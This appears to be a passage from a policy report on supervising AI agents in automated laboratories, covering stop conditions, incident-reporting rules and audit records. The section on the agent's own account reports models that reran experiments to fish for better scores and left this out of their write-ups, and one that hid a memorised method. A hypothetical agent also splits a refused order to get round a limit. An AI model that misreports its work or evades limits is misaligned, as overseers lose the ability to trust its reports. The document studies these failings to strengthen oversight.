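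In *Nature*'s news story, which Turner quotes, the synthetic biologist Julius Lucks doubted that people watch AutoDNA closely enough, saying that whoever sets up a run is then "not in the loop" and loses track of it. Haibo Chen, one of the system's creators, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, with steps that a person must authorise and a way to monitor and pause experiments. Chen concedes much of the objection by treating these safeguards as still to be added. The plan would combine approval for some steps with monitoring for the others, and the hard part is deciding which steps need approval.

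James Zou, in a commentary published with the paper, distinguished operational safety from biosecurity. AutoDNA simulates the code for its instruments before running it, which can catch an attempt to measure a sample that is not yet in the machine. The simulation would run the same way if the DNA coded for a toxin, so Zou wants someone to screen proposed experiments before they start. Turner adds that evaluators should test whether the screening works on the complete system, with agents that can act as well as write text.

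AutoDNA's demonstrations used DNA without putting it into cells, which NIH's rules mostly exempt from committee review. If a laboratory doing such work accepted requests from outsiders, its own screening might be the only check on what it made for them.

Le Cong, a Stanford professor who co-founded the laboratory-AI projects LabOS and MedOS, told the biotechnology magazine GEN that AI should carry out experiments while people frame the objectives, set the constraints, govern the risks and interpret the results. Cong compared this to using driverless cars, where people should choose the destination but need not always drive. Cong says these cars crash 68% less often per mile than human drivers.

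Cong and Lucks disagree less than this suggests. Cong calls a fully self-driving laboratory a bad idea and recommends adding a sentence to the agent's instructions: "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." That would bring people back in when the work departs from the protocol, whereas Lucks wants them to keep track of it while it runs.

Cong's division of labour is sound for routine work within tight limits, but the sentence in the prompt is a weak way to enforce it, because an agent may not follow its prompt. The sentence also suits an agent that follows a protocol better than one that designs new experiments, because the protocol covers almost nothing the second agent does. Software that enforces approved limits, as in the Toronto study, solves both problems.

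The car comparison is even weaker. Investigators can count crashes and miles on public roads, but laboratories have no comparable figures for agents. A driving system also faces much the same hazards every day, while an agent doing research is supposed to try things that nobody has tried.

Cong expects automation to take over much of the hands-on work and to blur the line between senior and junior scientists. That could weaken supervision. People learn what a failing reaction looks or smells like by working at a bench, and a scientist who has only set goals for agents may not know when to stop an experiment. Institutions that use agents heavily should therefore keep some manual work in their training.

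Reviewing a run afterwards is still appropriate where mistakes would do little harm. Delley and colleagues built a system that reconstructs each run for a scientist, matching every line of code to video of the robot and a history of each well. Reading this record the next morning is enough supervision for an experiment with food dyes, but when a culture could infect someone, a person has to be able to intervene during the work.

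### Watching at night

A person who watches from home can prevent harm only if the whole response takes less time than the hazard needs to develop:

detect + notice + decide + stop < time until harm

Suppose the equipment sends an alert at once, and the student on call takes six minutes to wake and read it, four to log in and check the cameras, and one to stop the machine. Eleven minutes is fast enough for a freezer that will take two hours to warm up, but far too slow for burning solvent. A graduate student answering alerts from bed, as at the A-Lab, can therefore supervise slow failures, but the equipment has to respond to fast ones automatically.

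People also miss alerts. If the laboratory sends two a week and the student sleeps through one in ten, about ten a year go unanswered. A second person on call who also misses one in ten would bring that down to about one, provided their misses are unrelated. A failed phone network or messaging service would cut off both people.

Cameras can help detect hazards that do not stop the machines. Chemist Eye, a monitoring system built by Munguia-Galeano and colleagues at the University of Liverpool, checks for people without lab coats, people who have fallen, and hot spots. If it detects a fall or a hot spot, it tries to move the mobile robots out of the way and messages staff on Slack. If someone is not wearing a lab coat, it freezes the robots and plays a spoken warning, then alerts staff if the person still has not put one on after ten minutes.

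The team reports that Chemist Eye spotted hazards with 88% accuracy and made decisions with 95% accuracy. The first figure measures how well it recognised missing lab coats and fallen people in recorded images. The second is its success rate at choosing safe places for the robots, which it reached only when ordinary software had already removed the dangerous positions from its list of options. Without any list, it succeeded in only two to six of every ten trials. The researchers replayed recorded data in a simulation and did not start real fires.

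Neither figure measures how well Chemist Eye would detect a fire, which it does with an infrared camera. The camera checks whether a chosen spot, such as a hotplate, has passed a set temperature, and reports within about a third of a second. The team acknowledges that a solvent fire can spread within seconds, probably before the robots could reach safety. Chemist Eye also cannot detect when an agent has chosen the wrong reagent.

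False alarms could be a bigger problem in daily use than missed accidents. On a harder set of images, with several people partly hidden from view, the best model recognised 97% of the people who were down but wrongly raised the alarm for 17% of those who were not. If a camera checked one working chemist every minute for eight hours, that rate would produce

480 × 0.17 ≈ 82

false alarms in a day. Most people would mute the channel by lunchtime. The real number should be lower, since the images were deliberately difficult, and the software could wait for several alarming images in a row. Even so, a laboratory should measure false alarms in its own rooms before it relies on anyone to answer them.

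GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* calls for physical containment standards for self-driving laboratories, with conditions under which an experiment must stop for review. This safeguard does not depend on someone being awake to watch the experiment. A laboratory could adopt similar conditions now, with thresholds suited to its own hazards.

| Stop condition | What the system does |
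|---|---|
| Nobody answers an alert within ten minutes | Finishes or safely abandons the current step, closes the vessels and starts nothing new |
| A safety sensor stops reporting | Stops heating and adding reagents |
| Someone opens the robot's enclosure | Freezes the robot |
| The agent mentions a hazard in its own notes | Holds the step until a second person has read the warning |
| The software refuses three requests in a row | Pauses the campaign |
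| The model or its settings change | Runs no experiments until the agent passes its tests again |

The fourth condition comes from the SayDo results. In the tests that gave models one command at a time, the models had flagged the hazard before 55% of their unsafe actions. Software that searched the agent's notes for such warnings could have stopped roughly half of the unsafe actions. It would also halt some harmless work, because cautious models often mention hazards.

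Stopping an experiment can also be risky. A reaction that gives off heat may need its stirrer and coolant to keep running, and a robot that stops while holding an open culture leaves it exposed to the room. Someone who understands the experiment has to define a safe state for each stage before the run begins. A person should also find out why the system stopped and then decide when to restart it, because an agent allowed to clear its own alarms could carry on without investigating the cause.

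## What counts as an incident, and who reports it

Several federal rules determine whether an automated laboratory must report a stopped run or an accident to anyone outside it. Most apply when someone is injured or a hazard escapes. But an AI agent can break the terms of its approval, or nearly cause an accident, without injuring anyone or releasing anything.

### Harm, release, breach and near miss

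An event is an incident if it involves harm, a release, or a breach of approval. Harm means an injury or illness. A release is the escape of a hazardous material from its containment, whether or not it reaches anyone. A breach of approval is work outside the conditions that a committee or employer set, even if nothing escapes. A near miss is an event that could have become a harmful incident but did not.

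One event can fall under several headings. If an agent puts 60 millilitres of culture into a vessel approved for 50, it has breached its approval. If the vessel overflows, the event is also a release, and if the technician who cleans up falls ill, it has also caused harm.

Near misses are the hardest to define for an agent. When an agent requests the wrong bottle and software refuses, the laboratory has a record, whereas a chemist who reaches for the wrong bottle and puts it back leaves none. Most of these records are unimportant. In the Toronto dye study, for example, software refused or deferred 12 requests, none of which involved a chemical hazard. If a laboratory called every refusal a near miss, its staff would soon stop reading the list. A better test is whether the request would have been dangerous if the check had failed. By that test, an order for twice the safe amount of a reagent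 that heats up is a near miss, but a repeated request for a harmless measurement is not.

### Triggers and deadlines

Four federal regimes matter most to laboratories, and NIH is replacing its own. The table includes both the current Guidelines and the draft.

| Regime | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current NIH Guidelines | The institution | Significant problems, violations, and significant accidents or illnesses | 30 days, or immediately for clear exposures at BSL-2 and clear or potential exposures at BSL-3 and BSL-4 |
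| Draft NIH policy | The institution, through its biosafety committee | Confirmed or potential laboratory infections; releases that could endanger the community; any incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4; BSL-2 exposures that need treatment specific to the organism; compliance violations at any level | Notice within 24 hours and a full report within 30 days |
| OSHA | The employer | A worker's death, hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye | 8 hours for a death, 24 hours for the others |
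| Chemical Safety Board | The owner or operator of the site | A release that causes death, hospital admission or at least $1 million in damage | 8 hours |
| Federal Select Agent Program | The registered institution | Theft, loss or release of a listed pathogen or toxin, including exposure of staff | Immediately, with a written report within seven days |

NIH's *FAQs on Incident Reporting* (2022) sets out the current biological rules. Under the draft, the investigator would report an incident to the institution, and the committee would review the response and notify NIH where required. Lower-risk incidents, such as a BSL-2 accident that needed only first aid, would not go beyond the committee. Minor spills of low-risk organisms would generally need no report if staff cleaned them up and containment held.

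The draft would also require institutions to post incident reports on their websites, including reports that go only to the committee. According to NIH, people can currently get incident reports through the Freedom of Information Act.

OSHA's *Reporting fatalities, hospitalizations, amputations, and losses of an eye* covers injuries to employees. An employer must report a death only if it occurs within 30 days of the incident, and the other outcomes only if they occur within 24 hours. Burns that require hospitalization usually do so within that time, but many infections take longer.

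The Chemical Safety Board, a small federal agency, investigates the causes of chemical accidents. Its rule, *Reporting of Accidental Releases* (2020), covers releases into indoor as well as outdoor air and sets no minimum quantity, so a few grams of vapour in a robot's room can qualify if they put someone in hospital. Lost production also counts towards the $1 million damage threshold for reporting. The board's guidance on the rule, also titled *Reporting of Accidental Releases* (2022), gives the example of a small fire that damages a pump. Replacing the pump costs less than $100,000, but lost production costs $250,000 a day for five days, so the operator would probably have to report the fire.

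### When the clock starts

These deadlines are hard to apply when nobody is present. Chemical Safety Board guidance covers releases at sites that may be empty. Operators cannot report a release they do not know about, so the Board expects them to report it promptly on discovery and explain the delay. The draft NIH policy also refers to when the institution becomes aware of an incident.

If a sensor records a leak at 2 a.m. on Saturday and nobody reads the log until Monday, the draft does not specify on which day the institution became aware of it. Under OSHA's rule, the reporting period starts when someone reports the event to the employer or to "any of your agent(s)", a phrase that predates AI agents and means people who act for the employer. If the period starts only when someone reads the log, a company could delay its reports by employing fewer people to notice accidents. A laboratory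 could avoid both problems by counting from the time in the log and having someone read the log every day, including weekends.

Cloud laboratories add a second delay, because the people who learn of an accident may work for a different organisation from the scientist whose agent ordered the experiment. If a robot injures a technician, the cloud laboratory has to tell OSHA, but OSHA's rule doesn't require it to tell the customer. The customer's university may still have to report the injury to NIH within 24 hours of learning about it. Contracts with cloud laboratories should therefore require same-day notice of any incident involving the customer's work.

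### The Chemical Safety Board's uncertain future

The Board has fewer than 50 employees, and only two of its five seats are filled, so it lacks a quorum. Both members' terms end in February 2027, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* (2026). The White House has again proposed ending the Board's funding, arguing that the Board duplicates work by OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Congress has rejected such proposals before. A House bill for fiscal 2027 would give the Board $8 million, which House Appropriations Committee Democrats say is $6 million below the 2026 level. The Board's funding for the year was still unsettled in August, when both chambers had passed stopgap bills running only to early December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026).

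The Board was still working in September, when it published a report that traced an explosion at a Shell plant in Pennsylvania to valves that opened inadvertently (gHale, 2026, *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast*). The explosion caused $95 million in damage.

The EPA enforces the regulation that requires releases to be reported, so the duty to report continues when the Board lacks a quorum. Losing the Board would affect investigations more than reporting. In Maui News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters*, the former OSHA official Jordan Barab explains that OSHA and the EPA mainly determine whether a company broke existing rules, while the Board looks for root causes that the rules may not cover. An accident caused by an AI agent could easily break no rule, since few rules mention agents.

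### A harmless breach can require a federal report

The draft NIH policy would require a report of "any compliance violations at any BSL/ABSL" (ABSL refers to laboratories with animals). Suppose a committee has approved growing a harmless modified strain at BSL-1 in volumes of up to 50 millilitres, and the agent grows 60. This would have to be reported because it breaks a condition of the approval, even though nobody could fall ill.

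It is unclear whether the university would have to report the ten extra millilitres of harmless bacteria to NIH. The list's introductory sentence refers to incidents that "pose a significant risk to human health", which the extra volume does not. But the draft's examples of violations include a failure to maintain committee approval, which may pose no risk either, and NIH's incident form has a box for failure to follow "approval requirements". A cautious university would therefore report the extra volume.

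The current Guidelines give institutions 30 days to report violations. Under the draft, they would have to notify NIH within a day, analyse the root cause, describe their corrective action and post the result online. That is reasonable when a scientist forgets to renew an approval, but an agent that runs 1,000 experiments a day and harmlessly exceeds a limit in one of every 1,000 would require a new federal report every day.

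A laboratory could avoid these reports by asking its committee for looser limits, which would defeat their purpose. It could instead have software block any request outside the limits, so that the request never becomes a violation. NIH could encourage the second choice by letting laboratories report harmless breaches in a monthly summary, provided that nothing escaped, nobody was exposed and the organism was low-risk. All other breaches should still require notice within 24 hours.

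Chemical safety rules leave a gap in reporting. If an agent crosses a prior-approval threshold in the chemical hygiene plan and nothing goes wrong, the employer has no duty to tell any federal agency, even if this happens repeatedly.

### Five events

The table applies the four regimes to five events at a hypothetical private university with NIH funding, where an agent directs robots in a BSL-2 laboratory. For NIH, it uses the draft policy.

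| Event | NIH | OSHA | Chemical Safety Board | Select Agent Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software blocks the agent's order for a ten-litre culture of a pathogen | No report | No report | No report | No report |
| The agent uses a harmless modified strain that the committee had not approved, and nothing escapes | Probably, within 24 hours | No report | No report | No report |
| A robot swaps two tubes, and staff handle a pathogen as a harmless strain until sequencing reveals the mistake a week later | Within 24 hours of discovery | No report | No report | Only if the pathogen is listed |
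| A solvent fire in an empty room destroys equipment worth $60,000 | Only if it affected biohazards | No report | Only if the total loss reaches $1 million | Only if a listed pathogen or toxin escaped or was lost |
| A technician catches an infection from a contaminated robot and enters hospital three days later | Within 24 hours | Only if the technician dies within 30 days of exposure | No report | Only if the pathogen is listed |

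Nobody has to report the blocked order to any of the four bodies. The fire also needs no federal report if it burned only solvent and equipment, although the fire department or the insurer may hear of it. Both events are among the most useful for other laboratories to know about, because they show what the agent will attempt and what the equipment does when nobody is there.

Income lost while the damaged robot is out of use could still make the fire reportable. If the robot earned $20,000 a day, it would have to stand idle for 47 days before the total loss reached $1 million. The Board's guidance suggests that lost income from undamaged robots would not count if the university stopped them purely as a precaution. This is sensible, because an operator should not have to choose between pausing for safety and avoiding a report.

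The harmless strain is more likely to be reported to NIH than the fire, even though the fire was more dangerous. NIH's list of reportable incidents includes breaches of approval, while the chemical rules require a report only after serious harm or very expensive damage.

By the time anyone discovers the swapped tubes, staff may have carried the pathogen home or thrown it out as ordinary waste, and the best moment for preventive treatment may have passed. The 24 hours run from discovery, so the university could report the swap eight days after it happened and still meet its deadline. Checking a few samples every day would do more good than faster reporting.

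OSHA's rule counts a hospital admission only if it happens within 24 hours of the incident, and many infections take longer than that to cause symptoms. OSHA would therefore hear about a technician whose hand was crushed by a robot, but it usually wouldn't hear about the infected technician unless the infection was fatal.

British employers would have to report some events that American employers do not. The Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences Regulations 2013 cover fires that stop normal work for more than 24 hours, and accidents that could have released a biological agent likely to cause severe human illness, even if nothing escaped. The draft NIH policy comes close to this at BSL-3 and BSL-4, where institutions would have to report an equipment failure that could have led to a release, even if the backup system worked. If software blocked an AI agent's dangerous order,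 the event might go unreported even at those levels, because it is not an equipment failure.

### The batches before the Texas Tech explosion

In January 2010, a graduate student at Texas Tech University lost three fingers, burned his hands and face, and injured an eye when a compound he was stirring detonated. The Chemical Safety Board's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion* describes a series of harmless breaches that went unnoticed in the weeks before the accident.

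The research group made new explosive compounds for a project on detecting explosives, funded by the Department of Homeland Security. The two principal investigators had set a limit of 100 milligrams per batch. They told some students about it and assumed senior students would tell newer ones. None of the students the Board interviewed knew of a strict 100-milligram limit. They thought they should make "very small amounts", by which they meant 200 to 300 milligrams.

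About a month before the explosion, the injured student and a first-year colleague began making batches of 50 to 300 milligrams. The largest were three times the limit, and nothing went wrong. The students also found that small amounts did not ignite or explode on impact when wet with water or the solvent hexane.

The students needed several batches for their tests and worried that the batches would differ, so they decided to make about ten grams at once, 100 times the limit. They did not consult the investigators, and no written policy required them to. The senior student wet about half the product with hexane and gently broke up the clumps, wearing goggles. He took the goggles off, walked away, then came back to stir the product once more.

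Every batch above 100 milligrams could have revealed that the students did not know the limit. But their notebooks had no dates and did not always record the amounts, so even an attentive supervisor might have missed the pattern. The Chemical Safety Board also found that the university had not always documented, tracked or communicated the lessons of earlier laboratory incidents. Reporting the oversized batches would at least have given the investigators a reason to repeat the limit. That alone might not have prevented the explosion, since the Board found weaknesses at every level of safety management and nobody had formally assessed the larger batch.

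Texas Tech stopped its work on explosives for about four months, and some partner universities stopped for up to ten. The Chemical Safety Board recommended that the American Chemical Society write hazard-evaluation guidelines for laboratories (*CSB Releases Investigation into 2010 Texas Tech Laboratory Accident*, 2011). In 2014, Texas Tech started an online system for reporting near misses. People can use it anonymously (Chemical Safety Board, 2015).

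An agent would have the same reasons as the students to make one large batch, because it saves time and removes variation between batches. Software could refuse anything above 100 milligrams, but only if someone had entered the limit. Otherwise, the laboratory would probably have exact figures showing the batches getting larger, but no one would be checking them, and federal rules would not require anyone to. Under the Board's 2020 rule, the university would now have to report an explosion that put a student in hospital, but it would still not have to report the 300-milligram batches.

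### Where a near miss can go

The draft NIH policy proposes a National Biosafety Data and Safety Analysis Center, an independent research centre that would collect and study reports of near misses, smaller failures and problems with procedures. These could include events like the blocked order for ten litres. Reporting would be voluntary and confidential. The centre would remove identifying details, and institutions could choose how much scientific information to share.

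NIH promises not to use these reports for enforcement or funding decisions unless the incident caused an environmental release or a laboratory infection. An institution may not know whether either has happened when it reports. Suppose a glove tears on Monday, the technician seems fine, and the university sends a near-miss report on Tuesday. If the technician falls ill from the exposure ten days later, the promise no longer covers the report.

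The promise also binds only NIH, so OSHA, a city health department or an injured worker's lawyer could still ask for the same facts. A report to the centre would not replace a mandatory one. If the agent's harmless 60-millilitre culture counts as a compliance violation, the university would have to publish a report about it under its own name, which makes a second, confidential report much less attractive. NIH could widen the protection to cover harmless breaches that an institution finds and reports itself, unless the institution broke the rules deliberately or had ignored the same problem before.

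GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, has proposed a central registry of incidents and near misses in biological work that uses AI, with an agreed way of classifying them. The registry would build on existing systems, such as that of the Federal Select Agent Program, but would include more participants. GovAI expects AI to increase the amount of biological work and to bring in hobbyists, new companies and poorly funded laboratories that have little biosafety experience. NIH's rules apply to few of these groups, so a registry open to them could record accidents that would not be reported to the NIH centre.

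An agreed classification may be the most useful part of the proposal. If one laboratory counts every refused command as a near miss and another counts only those that came close to hurting someone, nobody can compare their figures. If both used the same code for "software blocked an unsafe quantity", others could see which models specify unsafe quantities most often. The registry would still need a chemical counterpart for non-biological incidents, such as an agent overheating a solvent.

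Fear of blame may discourage reporting of near misses less when agents cause them than when people do. A student may worry about a supervisor's opinion, but an agent has no career to protect, and software can send the report automatically. Companies are more likely to be reluctant, since they may not want customers to read how often their agent tried something dangerous. Confidential reporting therefore still matters, although a registry that hid the model's name would lose much of its value.

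### Whether AI incident laws would apply

Two recent laws require AI developers to report serious incidents. Neither was written with laboratories in mind.

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident to national authorities, generally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. Serious incidents include death and serious harm to health, property or the environment, so the harm from a bad laboratory accident would qualify. The EU has moved to postpone the high-risk rules, which were due to apply in August 2026.

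Article 73 would not apply to most lab agents anyway, because choosing experiments is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. An agent that also served as a safety component of a machine might be covered. The Act also exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. This exemption would cover an agent built for a university's self-driving laboratory, but not one that a factory used to run production.

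Different reporting rules apply to general-purpose models such as GPT-5, which are not built solely for research. If such a model is powerful enough to fall into the Act's class of models with "systemic risk", Article 55 requires the company that offers it to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The company could report a fatal laboratory accident this way, but only if it heard about the accident, and Article 55 does not require the laboratory to tell the company.

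California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Part of the definition covers catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Only certain causes count, such as help with a biological weapon, so an ordinary accident would not qualify.

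Another part of the definition covers loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. If an agent got around its approved limits and a technician was infected as a result, the incident could plausibly qualify, though the law does not define "loss of control" and a developer could dispute that this was one. If the agent stayed within its limits and the limits were wrong, the law would probably not apply.

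Of the five invented events, only the technician's infection has a realistic chance of triggering either law, and only through the developer. A laboratory should tell the developer about serious incidents anyway, because the same model may be running in hundreds of other laboratories. SB 53 also gives the public a way to report critical safety incidents, which a laboratory could use if it thought the developer was not taking the problem seriously.

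### Counting runs as well as incidents

A laboratory can become safer per experiment and still have more accidents. The expected number of incidents is the number of runs multiplied by the chance of an incident in each run:

incidents = runs × risk per run

Suppose people in a laboratory do 1,000 runs a year, with one incident in every 1,000 runs. They can expect one incident a year. An agent then takes over and does a hundred times as many runs, each with a tenth of the risk:

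| | Runs per year | Risk per run | Expected incidents per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Agent | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |

An agent's developer could truthfully advertise a 90% reduction in risk per run even if the biological safety officer saw ten times as many incidents, because the agent did 100 times as many runs. To keep the number at one a year, the agent would have to cut the risk per run by a factor of 100. Incident counts should also record quantities, since ten spills of 20 microlitres may be preferable to one spill of a litre.

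The reports that NIH proposes to collect would not provide the developer's figure or the officer's. The draft form has fields for who was involved, what training they had and which equipment failed, but not for the number of runs or whether software chose the step that went wrong. Someone could mention an agent in the narrative, but NIH would have to read every narrative to count the incidents that involved one. With two extra questions on the form, NIH could use its planned annual summary to compare experiments chosen by agents with those chosen by people, at least roughly. It would also need the number of runs from laboratories that had no incidents, which it could collect once a year.

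Near misses would reveal a change in risk sooner than incidents would. Suppose an agent does 1,000 runs a day and has one incident in every 10,000 runs, or about one every ten days. If it had 20 near misses for each incident, it would have about two near misses a day. After an update that doubled both rates, the safety officer might need months of incident data to be confident that something had changed, but a week or two of near-miss data could be enough. Comparing near-miss counts works only if the laboratory keeps its definition of a near miss fixed, since a stricter software check would raise the count without making the agent more dangerous.

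## The records an investigation needs

A university can report an incident within 24 hours and still be unable to explain it. At Texas Tech, investigators could make up for undated notebooks by asking the students what they had made and why. When an agent has run the experiment, investigators can question it, but it might have no memory of the run, and the model answering might be a newer version than the one that ordered the experiment. Most of the explanation therefore has to come from records made at the time.

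An investigator needs to know what the agent proposed, which version of the model proposed it, and what information it had. They also need to know who or what permitted the experiment, what the machines did, what the sensors measured, and who could have stopped the work. Automated laboratories record a great deal by default, but even a log thousands of pages long can lack some of this information.

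### A minimum audit record

An audit record is a time-stamped account of what an agent proposed, what the laboratory permitted or refused, and what the machines then did, in a form that other people can check. The table lists what the record contains, based on the questions an investigator would ask.

| Question | What to record | Source of the entry |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent propose? | Every request in full, including those that the software refused or the agent withdrew | Control software |
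| Which model proposed it? | Exact version, settings, standing instructions and tools | Control software |
| What information did it have? | The results, documents, search results and staff messages it received | Control software |
| Who or what permitted it? | The limits in force, the result of each check, and the name of anyone who approved | Approval system |
| Had anyone changed the limits? | Old and new values, the reason, who asked and who agreed | Approval system |
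| What did the machines do? | Commands received, steps completed, faults, and batch numbers of materials | Each machine |
| What did the sensors show? | Raw readings, date of last calibration, and any gaps | Each sensor |
| Who could have stopped it? | The person on call, alerts sent and read, and every use of a stop control | Alert system |

Each entry also needs an experiment number and a time, including the time zone. If the agent runs on a server in California and the robot is in Boston, their local clocks differ by three hours, and an investigator could wrongly conclude that an alert came before a spill and was ignored. The European Union's draft rules for computer systems in drug factories would require software to log the time zone of every electronic signature, according to the practitioner's commentary *Draft Annex 11, Section 13*. American rules require only the date and time.

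The record should include refused requests because they can change how an investigator interprets permitted ones. Suppose software refuses an agent's order for 60 millilitres of culture, and the agent then places two orders for 30 millilitres in the same vessel. If the log omits the refusal, an investigator would see two ordinary orders and miss that the agent got around a limit, whether or not it meant to.

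An investigation also needs a record of changes to the limits. In the Toronto dye study, a researcher raised the maximum number of injections to 30 outside the approval step, so anyone who later read only the current limit would have thought 30 had been approved.

That study also shows that even a good log can easily miss something. Liu and colleagues kept an ordered trace of every call the agent made and counted 12 refused or deferred requests. A thirteenth refusal came after they had exported the trace, so it is missing from the count. The instrument had rejected the agent's request because someone was operating it directly through the manufacturer's software, which the agent's log did not cover. The team lists a single log of sample preparation, instrument use, agent choices and human interventions as future work.

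The Toronto system attributes actions to the owner of the project's online workspace, which makes sense for deciding who may use the instrument. But an investigator also needs to know whether the owner, a colleague or the agent took each action. The agent should have its own account, linked to the person responsible for it.

All of these records except video take up little storage space. If an agent makes 1,000 requests a day and each needs 100 kilobytes of text, a year's requests take up about 37 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. One camera recording continuously at a gigabyte an hour would produce nearly 9,000 gigabytes a year. A laboratory could reasonably keep all the text and delete ordinary video after a few months, as long as an incident or near miss automatically stops the deletion.

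### Notebooks, logs and evidence

A laboratory notebook records what the scientist was trying to do and what the results seemed to mean, while a software log lists events as the software registered them. Whether a notebook entry or a log line counts as evidence depends on the claim it is meant to support.

Suppose an agent grows bacteria overnight. Its notebook entry reads "good growth at 37°C", and the log contains a command setting the incubator to 37°C. Both are accurate records, but neither is good evidence that the culture was at 37°C. If the incubator's heater had stuck on, a separate, recently calibrated thermometer might have read 43°C.

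Xu and colleagues distinguish the commanded, realised and observed conditions of an experiment. Here the commanded condition was 37°C, the realised condition was the culture's true temperature, which nobody knows exactly, and the observed condition was the thermometer reading. A log of commands covers only the commanded condition. In the Google dilution test, for example, the commands specified a far weaker dye than the wells contained.

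Scientific claims can also fail for lack of evidence. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap published by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, gives the example of a widely cited result in automated materials discovery. A published correction later explained that its "novel" compounds were new to the prediction software but not necessarily to science, and removed one that had leaked from the software's training data. The roadmap recommends enforcing provenance, the history of where data came from, when the data is captured. For a lab agent, that could mean software that won't store a measurement without the sample number, the instrument and the calibration date, since people rarely fill in such details correctly a month later.

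### Why the agent's own account is not enough

Notebook entries like the ones GPT-5 wrote at Ginkgo are useful, but a laboratory should not rely on them to establish what happened.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an example of the problem that the research group Epoch AI found in October 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training method for AI models. Neither came close to a recent human method. Both then repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score more likely by chance. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 wrote that the extra runs were "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

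Its final write-up barely mentioned the repeats, and only for some of the measurements. Sol's left them out. The write-ups also described the new methods in detail without making clear that these methods did little or built on existing work. Owen and Bye note that none of this was directly untrue.

A laboratory agent could do the same by running a reaction ten times and reporting only the best yield. This would exaggerate the result, but the chemical hygiene officer would be more concerned about the nine unreported reactions, their waste and any exposure they caused. Epoch AI's test involved only computing, and Owen and Bye could not tell whether the models were cheating, confused or incoherent. An investigator would need records of the missing runs whatever the explanation.

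Investigators also cannot rely on an agent to list the information it used. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, did better on the same task by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had evidently memorised. It searched the code it was given for the method's abbreviation but did not mention the method when it described its work. The record included the search only because software had logged it.

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. An investigator would want to read it, but it may not match the computation that produced the decision. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a structural gap between the reasoning a model reports and the factors that drive its output. The size of the gap varies with the model and the task. Even an accurate chain of thought can leave out the factor that mattered most.

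*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) gives several reasons for the mismatch. The text may justify a choice the model has already made, serve as a working aid rather than a full explanation, or encode information that a human reader can't see. No leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of tests for it, so a laboratory cannot look up how far to trust its agent's reasoning.

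The text is still worth keeping. The models' own transcripts exposed the reruns in Epoch AI's test, and in the SayDo robot tests the models usually flagged a hazard before acting unsafely. A written warning is strong evidence that the model had detected the hazard, but the absence of a warning is much weaker evidence that it hadn't.

An investigator can also test an agent's stated reason. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent, describes changing the factor the model called decisive in its reasoning and checking whether its decision changes accordingly. If an agent wrote that it chose a high temperature because the catalyst was old, the investigator could give it the same information, except that the catalyst is fresh. If the agent still chose the high temperature, the catalyst's age probably wasn't the reason. The test requires the original information, the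 original model version and several repetitions.

### What existing standards provide

The most detailed record-keeping rules come from drug regulation. In the United States, 21 CFR Part 11 sets the Food and Drug Administration's conditions for accepting electronic records in place of paper. It requires the computer to keep a secure audit trail of the date and time when operators create, change or delete a record, and a change must not hide the earlier value. Pharmaguideline (2014), an industry guidance site, also recommends recording the reason for each change and any failed attempts to log on. Failed log-ons are the closest equivalent in a drug company's records to an agent's refused requests.

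Part 11 applies only to records that the agency's other rules require, so most university experiments fall outside it. It also mainly concerns the integrity of records. An agent could order a dangerous reaction and still leave a flawless audit trail, as long as it logged the reaction accurately and never altered the entry.

Good laboratory practice, or GLP, is a set of rules for safety studies that companies submit to regulators. It comes closer to what an investigator needs because it requires an approved study plan, preserved raw data and one named director responsible for the study. The American version also requires the laboratory to identify the person responsible for entering data into an automated system. That rule was written for people entering data themselves. A laboratory could comply with its wording by entering the scientist's name for each of an agent's 1,000 daily requests,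 but the records wouldn't show who chose them.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that maintains the international principles of good laboratory practice (GLP), has separate guidance on computer systems. It added a supplement on cloud computing to this guidance in June 2023, according to slides by Alstrup (2024), a Danish medicines inspector. The supplement covers data and software on other companies' servers, not cloud laboratories. It is still relevant to an agent that runs on a hosted model, because part of the record may be on the developer's servers, where the laboratory cannot control how long it is kept.

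Europe's current rule on computer systems in drug manufacturing, Annex 11, dates from 2011. It starts from the principle that replacing a manual operation with a computer should not reduce quality or control (European Commission, 2011). Under this rule, manufacturers need only consider an audit trail, on the basis of risk. A draft revision would make audit trails mandatory for systems that control processes or manage data, according to ProPharma's *Annex 11 2011 Version vs. Annex 11 2025 Draft Version*.

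A new Annex 22 would cover AI. Under the 2025 draft, generative AI and language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications", meaning manufacturing uses that directly affect patients, product quality or data integrity. The European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) received about 1,300 comments on the draft. Many evidently disliked the exclusion, since EMA's (2026) announcement of a workshop in June and July reports support for allowing such models. The agency is now reassessing the exclusion, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*. It had hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the text was still a draft on 4 November.

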